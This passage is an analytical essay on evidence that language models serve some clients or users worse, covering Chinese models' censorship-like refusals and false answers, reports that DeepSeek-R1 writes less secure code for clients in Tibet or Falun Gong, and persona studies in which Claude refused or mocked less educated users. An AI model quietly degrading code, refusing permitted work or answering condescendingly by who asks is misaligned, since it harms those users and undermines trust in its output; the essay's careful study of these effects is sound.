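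|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 337 | 422 | 80% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 447 | 457 | 98% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 247 | 322 | 77% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 406 | 591 | 69% |
| Llama 2 (US) | 318 | 322 | 99% |
| Llama 2 uncensored (US) | 328 | 331 | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 (US) | 516 | 546 | 95% |
| GPT-4 (US) | 386 | 415 | 93% |
| GPT-4o (US) | 982 | 1,114 | 88% |

Across all questions, the Chinese models average 359 characters per response and the American models 506. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o, which writes long responses on every topic. Without it, the American average is 387.

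The ratio is more informative because it controls for each model's usual length. DeepSeek's answers were 31% shorter across all 145 questions than on the 30 less sensitive ones. The true contrast is larger because the 145 include the 30. But GPT-4o's answers were also shorter, by 12%, probably because there is more to write about Mao Zedong than about a local protest. Some of DeepSeek's difference may have the same cause, or may come from a length bias that varies by topic.

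Length also doesn't measure all of the harm, because a false answer can be as long as a true one. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

Chinese law is an obvious explanation. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and make companies responsible for keeping prohibited content out. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules, refused much less than the other Chinese models, although its academic origins might also explain that. Pan and Xu stress that their comparison can't show that regulation caused the difference.

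A company can comply with censorship law by placing a filter around the model instead of changing the model itself. Pan and Xu found that some prompts led Ernie Bot's service to erase the conversation. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines how such services carry out the required censorship. If a filter cuts or replaces an answer, the user gets poor service, but the answer's length is no longer evidence about the model.

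Training data could produce similar answers without any filter, since decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that models learn from. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on state-scripted text. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original model called it an autocracy.

American models show a milder version of this pattern. In the same report, raters found Claude Sonnet's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its answers in English 68.8% of the time. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives examples of ChatGPT answering differently in simplified characters, used in mainland China, than in traditional characters, used in Taiwan. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has approval to offer its models in China, so training data is a more likely cause than compliance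 with Chinese rules.

It can't be the whole explanation for the Chinese models, though. When Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, refusals fell, but the language of the question made much less difference than the country the model came from.

### Less secure code for some clients

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether political words in a prompt affect DeepSeek-R1's work on unrelated tasks. The researchers ran the published model directly, so an external filter could not have affected the results. A phrase in the system prompt identified the client, such as a financial institution in Tibet. R1 did each of 50 programming tasks five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt. A judging model rated the code's security. On a sample of 85 programs, its verdict on whether the code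 was vulnerable matched a human's 91% of the time.

When no client was named, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. These two cases differ in both the place and the kind of system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's test, which gives a rate of 22.8% for control systems in general. The rate for Tibet is 4.4 percentage points above that, rather than the 8.2 points that separate it from the rate with no client named.

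Each version of the prompt produced at most 250 programs. If we treat the programs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, so chance could easily explain the observed 4.4-point difference. CrowdStrike does report significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in northwest China) or Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China). However, the Washington Post's figure for control systems run by the Islamic State was 42.1%, far higher than its figure for Tibet.

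CrowdStrike also tested Western models but published their flaw rates only for prompts without these phrases (16% for one model, according to Lawfare). We therefore can't tell whether those models also write worse code for the Islamic State.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes four attempts to reproduce the effect CrowdStrike reported. None showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control. This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The attempt closest to the original used 100 programs per condition, and a test of that size would detect a rise from 19% to 27% only a little over a quarter of the time. In one of the tests, the grader rated 85% of the programs as vulnerable even without a political phrase, which left little room for the rate to rise.

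Booz Allen, which sells AI evaluations to the American government, ran a larger follow-up on newer models. Its report *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compared the code that models wrote for an unnamed client with the code they wrote for a US federal agency. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by about 130% for the agency, while the scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by 20% or less. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the agency. Booz Allen doesn't claim that any model inserted flaws deliberately, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out.

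Only 1,016 of Booz Allen's 3,389 runs produced scorable code, mainly because models refused the requests. If a model refuses more often for one client than for another, the remaining programs may come from different tasks, so the comparison is no longer matched. CrowdStrike's data has the same problem, since R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time.

Booz Allen used a better control in its test of refusals. It asked models for tools that US agencies could use against China, and for nearly identical tools to use against Russia. According to the technical appendix, every Chinese model always refused the China version and complied with the Russia version. This can't be right as written, because the same document gives average refusal rates of 8% to 80% for the China tasks. A consistent difference between the versions would still be informative, since a general reluctance to do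 military work couldn't explain it.

Most clients are less politically charged than these. *SecDrift* (2026) changed the client's sector and found no consistent effect on security, while the choice of model made a consistent difference. If the shelter and the hospital each asked for a booking system, this result suggests they should worry more about which model they use than about how they describe their work to it.

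### Users with different backgrounds

The quality of a model's answers can also depend on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user, varying the user's education, command of English and country. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography.

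Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. The other two models refused less than 2% of the time in both cases. Claude was condescending or mocking in about 44% of its refusals to less educated users, and some of these replies were in a caricature of broken English. Claude may have been continuing the biography as fiction, which wouldn't require any view about uneducated people.

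Other refusals were framed as protecting the user. In one, Claude wrote that the question seemed to be outside the user's experience in a small village, and that it did not want to mislead them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged models from answering when they might misinform someone, and that raters with less expertise may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes. Training meant to help these users could therefore have taught a model to serve them badly.

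These models are old, and the biographies, many of them machine-written, exaggerated the stereotypes. More recent studies of code have found smaller or less consistent effects. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that several measures of code quality varied with the user's persona, but it found no systematic pattern in security flaws. For GPT-OSS-120B, the number of flaws ranged from 34 to 71 across personas, compared with 48 when the prompt described no persona.

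Some spread of this kind is inevitable. With enough groups, one of them will always come out worst. Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, measured how much spread to expect from chance. They generated 30.7 million programs while assigning the model, rather than the user, a gender, a country or an occupation. Then they shuffled the results among the identities 1,000 times within each task and calculated

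excess = √(observed spread² − shuffled spread²)

or zero if the shuffled spread is larger. If the average lengths for different identities have a spread of 5 lines and shuffling produces 4, the excess is √(25 − 16) = 3 lines.

In the raw data, country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. After the correction, its typical spread was no larger than chance would produce. There were fewer programs for each country, so their averages varied more. Occupation had a small effect that remained after the correction, including a typical excess of 0.19 lines of code in the six combinations with the best data. But the occupations that got the code closest to a reference solution differed between models. The correlation between two models' rankings was typically 0.07, so no occupation ranked consistently high across models.

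### Worse service without a favourite

If a larger study confirmed that R1 writes less secure code for clients in Tibet, a hospital in Lhasa could expect worse service than one in Shanghai and would have good reason to use another model. The hospital wouldn't need to know the cause, because its patients' records would be just as exposed whether the flaws came from hostility, uneven training data or an attempt to comply with the law. To establish that the service is worse, an auditor needs matched requests, enough answers to rule out chance, and a measure of quality that matters to the client.

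Showing that R1 favours the Chinese government would take much more evidence, and CrowdStrike's best-known example suggests otherwise. An industrial control system in Tibet would probably run a power station or factory under Chinese administration, so insecure code would harm the side that R1 supposedly favours. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, so that these words make its behaviour worse in general. The high rate for the Islamic State fits this explanation well, since most writing about that group is negative.

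A learned hostility to Tibet could count as a preference, but if the word itself lowers the quality of any code written near it, that effect doesn't favour one outcome over another. A researcher could test which explanation is right by asking R1 to write the same program for a Tibetan exile group and for a Chinese ministry that monitors such groups, so that both prompts contain the word but different clients benefit. If both programs were equally insecure, the word would be the more likely cause. If only the exile group's program got worse, and other pairs of clients gave the same result, the quality of the code would depend on who benefits from it. The bias that Betley and colleagues found in the bet about giraffes is evidence of this kind.

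R1 would also have to be able to recognise the flaws. The researcher could have it review its own programs in a separate conversation that doesn't mention Tibet. If it misses the flaws there, it probably didn't add them to harm anyone.

The refusals to help Falun Gong look more like a decision about the group, because R1's reasoning sometimes mentions the group before it declines. But in the example CrowdStrike quotes, R1 wrote that helping "might be against policies", which sounds more like obedience to a rule than support for the government. To test this, a prompt could state that the operator's policy allows work for any religious organisation. If R1 still refused, chose other clients over Falun Gong when it could pick, and steered donors away from the group, it would be reasonable to call its bias against the group a preference, because the bias would appear in several kinds of behaviour.
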